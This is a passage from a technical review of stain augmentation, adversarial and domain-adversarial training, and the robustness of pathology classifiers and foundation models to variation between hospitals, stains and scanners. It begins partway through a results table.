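| Random stain changes, strong | 88.4% | 7.3 |
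| Random standards (RandStainNA) | 85.2% | 6.7 |
| Random stain changes, light | 80.4% | 6.6 |
| Normalization to one standard | 78.0% | 14.7 |
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 11.3 |
| Searched hue, saturation, contrast and sharpness changes | 56.4% | 7.1 |

The search leads the best random method by 5.5 points. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of that lead is about 3.3 points, so the lead could be partly luck. The search's smaller spread is a more convincing advantage, because a hospital trains a network only once, and a method whose results vary by 7 points from run to run could leave it with a poor one.

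The two methods also had very different limits. The strong random version changed each dye by up to 20%, while the search could change the amounts by up to 98.7% and rotate the dye colors by up to 20 degrees. Raising the random limit from 5% to 20% added 8 points, and a wider limit might have added more. Hong did not test random draws within the search's limits, which would have been the direct comparison. The closest test was a search for stain changes that made the images easier, which scored 71.4%, but that result is weak evidence about random changes.

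Gao and colleagues got 90.5% with random stain changes, which narrows the gap to 3.4 points, though the two experiments differ in training details. They also fine-tuned CLIP, a much larger pretrained network, on the same slides. It reached 96.0% at the unseen hospital without stain changes and 97.1% with random ones. Starting from a better network therefore helped more than the search did, and left less room for the search to improve accuracy.

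The choice of color space may not be why the hue and saturation search scored below ordinary training. The search also altered sharpness and contrast, and the limits on its changes were not based on real slides. Random hue and saturation shifts worked very well for Tellez and colleagues, so the search's low score does not prove that changes have to follow the physics of dyes.

Hong's limits come from data instead of guesswork, which is an improvement on the usual practice of choosing them by eye. The method measures how far the stain in each of 1,000 training images departs from the average and sets the limits to cover 99.7% of them. That is the 95% it aims for plus an allowance for sampling error of

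$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/0.05)}{2\times1000}}\approx0.047.$$

Hong concludes that each stain measurement from a new center will fall within its limit with at least 95% confidence. This would follow if the new center's images came from the same distribution as the 1,000 images, but they don't. The 1,000 images come from only three hospitals, and a fourth may use a dye that none of the three has. Even 1,000 images from three laboratories provide very little information about how much laboratories vary.

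An earlier toolbox, *REET* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2022), searches for the worst stain change along with blur, compression and other faults of digital slides. It saves training time by using each gradient calculation to update both the altered image and the network. Foote and colleagues report that a tumor detector trained this way became much harder to fool and slightly more accurate. Their tests simulated the same kinds of changes the toolbox produces, so they don't show how the detector would perform on slides from another hospital.

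### Training a network to hide the stain

In this field, "adversarial" can also describe a training method that doesn't attack the image. A domain-adversarial network has an extra part that learns to predict, from the network's internal signals, which hospital an image came from. The rest of the network learns to classify the tissue while making that prediction as hard as possible.

Marini, Atzori and colleagues (2022), in *H&E-adversarial network*, made the extra part predict the absorption strengths of the two dyes instead of the hospital. One hospital can produce several stains, and two hospitals can produce the same one, so the hospital is a poor stand-in for color. The shared layers, with weights $\theta$, follow the update

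$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{stain}}}{\partial\theta}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the stain matters. The minus sign inside the bracket does the work. It moves the shared layers toward lower classification error and toward *higher* error in predicting the stain. Marini and colleagues used eleven collections of colon and prostate slides, seven of them only for testing, and report better results than with stain augmentation, normalization or hiding the hospital.

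Other comparisons favor augmentation. *Domain-adversarial neural networks to address the appearance variability of histopathology images* (2017) found that color augmentation was the best single method on both its internal and external test sets, and that combining it with domain-adversarial training worked even better. In Hong's experiment, a domain-adversarial network scored 69.8%, only 6 points above ordinary training and far below training with random stain changes.

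Gao and colleagues offer a reason why training a network to discard features that identify a slide's hospital can backfire. Nearly half of the patients at one of the three training hospitals had later-stage breast cancer, while most patients at the other two had an earlier stage. Signs of advanced disease therefore help to identify both the hospital and tumors, so a network trained this way loses information it could use to detect tumors.

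They work this out for a simple linear model. Suppose $p$ features differ between hospitals, some useful for diagnosis and some not, and let $C$ be the extra error from ignoring all of them. With $D$ training hospitals, where $D$ is less than $p$, ordinary training has an expected extra error of at least

$$C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right).$$

With 3 hospitals and 30 features that differ between them, the error is at least $0.9C$, however many slides each hospital supplies. Ignoring all of these features gives an error of exactly $C$, and adding hospitals never reduces it. If training randomizes only the useless features, such as stain color, the network has fewer features left to separate into useful and useless, and once the number of hospitals $D$ is large enough, the error shrinks roughly as $\log D/D$. Three hospitals are too few for this last result to apply directly, but the model explains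 why one might randomize the stain and leave the other differences between hospitals unchanged.

### Does pixel-norm training help at a new hospital?

Pixel-norm training seems to leave accuracy at a new hospital about the same or slightly lower. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a public American slide collection and tested them on slides from hospitals in Aachen and Bern. The scores are AUCs for a ResNet, first on unaltered slides and then under the strongest of the three main pixel attacks.

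| Task and test hospital | Ordinary: unaltered | Pixel-norm: unaltered | Ordinary: attacked | Pixel-norm: attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney cancer type, Aachen | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.429 | 0.932 |
| Stomach cancer type, Bern | 0.782 | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.595 |

The training protects well against attacks on slides from the new hospital but doesn't help with its ordinary slides. The attack was also very weak compared with those in other experiments. Its limit of 0.0015 is less than half the step between stored color levels, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1, so it could hardly have prepared a network for a different stain. With 20% more hematoxylin, the red value of the purple pixel in the earlier example falls by 0.06, about 40 times the attack's limit.

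A larger limit of 2/255 didn't help with unfamiliar images either. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial training at this limit lowered accuracy on unseen kinds of picture by 5 to 17 points in four collections of non-medical images. In a medical task where the test images came from a different hospital, adversarial training made robustness to attacks carry over much better and had little effect on clean accuracy.

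General-purpose random changes look more useful. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that AugMix and RandAugment, which both apply random mixtures of image changes, improved most measures on Camelyon17. It also reports that training on adversarial examples barely changed even the networks' robustness to attack, which was already fairly high.

### When the strength of the stain is evidence

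Unusually dark nuclei are one of the signs of cancer, so the amount of dye is not entirely irrelevant to the diagnosis, though stain training assumes it is.

Suppose healthy nuclei hold 0.90 units of hematoxylin and tumor nuclei 1.20, and a network classifies anything above 1.05 as tumor. In a laboratory whose slides take up 20% more dye, these values become 1.08 and 1.44, so the network classifies every healthy nucleus as tumor. The ratio between the two is still 4 to 3, so a network that compares nuclei within one image can keep using their darkness. Training with stain changes applied to the whole image encourages this comparison. But the comparison fails when a patch contains only one kind of nucleus. The absolute amount of dye is then useful evidence, but stain training teaches the network to rely on it less.

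How much evidence disappears depends on the limits. Changes of up to 5% keep the two kinds of nucleus apart, since 0.90 rises to at most 0.945 and 1.20 falls to at least 1.14. Changes of 20% make them overlap. Hong's limit of 98.7% lets the search remove nearly all the hematoxylin, which would turn the purple pixel pale pink (0.94, 0.67, 0.82) and make the nucleus almost invisible. The method still did best at the unseen hospital, so finding tumors in those patches can't depend much on the absolute amount of dye.

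Tellez and colleagues' results with grayscale networks point to the same conclusion. With random brightness and contrast changes, these networks averaged 0.939, compared with 0.949 for color networks with stain changes. Tellez and colleagues take the gap as a sign that color carries useful information, but the gap is small.

For other stains, the strength of the color is the test result. Pathologists grade how strongly a brown dye marks HER2, a protein on the surface of breast cancer cells, to help choose a treatment. A network trained to ignore the strength of that color could not do this grading.

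### Are pathology foundation models robust to stains and scanners?

Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on huge collections of slides. They turn a piece of tissue into a list of numbers for other classifiers to use. Their varied pretraining has not solved the stain problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that the medical center affects their output to widely varying degrees. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that such models give different results for the same tissue on different scanners. A later benchmark, PathoROB, covers 20 models and 34 medical centers. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) summarizes its result as persistent sensitivity to non-biological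 differences.

Choosing the most accurate model doesn't ensure robustness to staining changes. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) examined many classifiers for microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect that affects the choice of cancer treatment. Their robustness to staining differed widely, and the better-performing ones tended, if anything, to be slightly less robust.

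The newer remedies mostly rely on fine-tuning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* uses images of matching tissue under several stains and scanners, and trains a small set of added weights so that the model represents matching pieces similarly, without needing diagnostic labels. Its use of real images resembles what worked for Cidon and colleagues, who found that real photographs from the second phone helped more than artificial color changes.

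*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that its recipe improved all ten models tested, raising their average PathoROB robustness score from 0.72 to 0.87 without reducing performance on other tasks. It also claims a 43% gain in overall performance, but that figure is calculated from the models' ranks on three benchmarks, so it doesn't mean 43% more correct answers.

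Many of these tests could miss changes in a model's confidence from one scanner to another. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* describes a study that scanned the same slides on different devices and found that the AUC stayed largely stable while the models' confidence shifted. For example, two tumors might score 0.7 and 0.6 on one scanner, and two healthy samples 0.4 and 0.3. If another scanner lowers every score by 0.2, the tumors still rank first and the AUC is still perfect, but a cutoff of 0.5 now misses one of them. The comparisons by Tellez and colleagues and by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues both rely on AUC, so a hospital that installs a network tested this way would still have to check its cutoff on its own slides.
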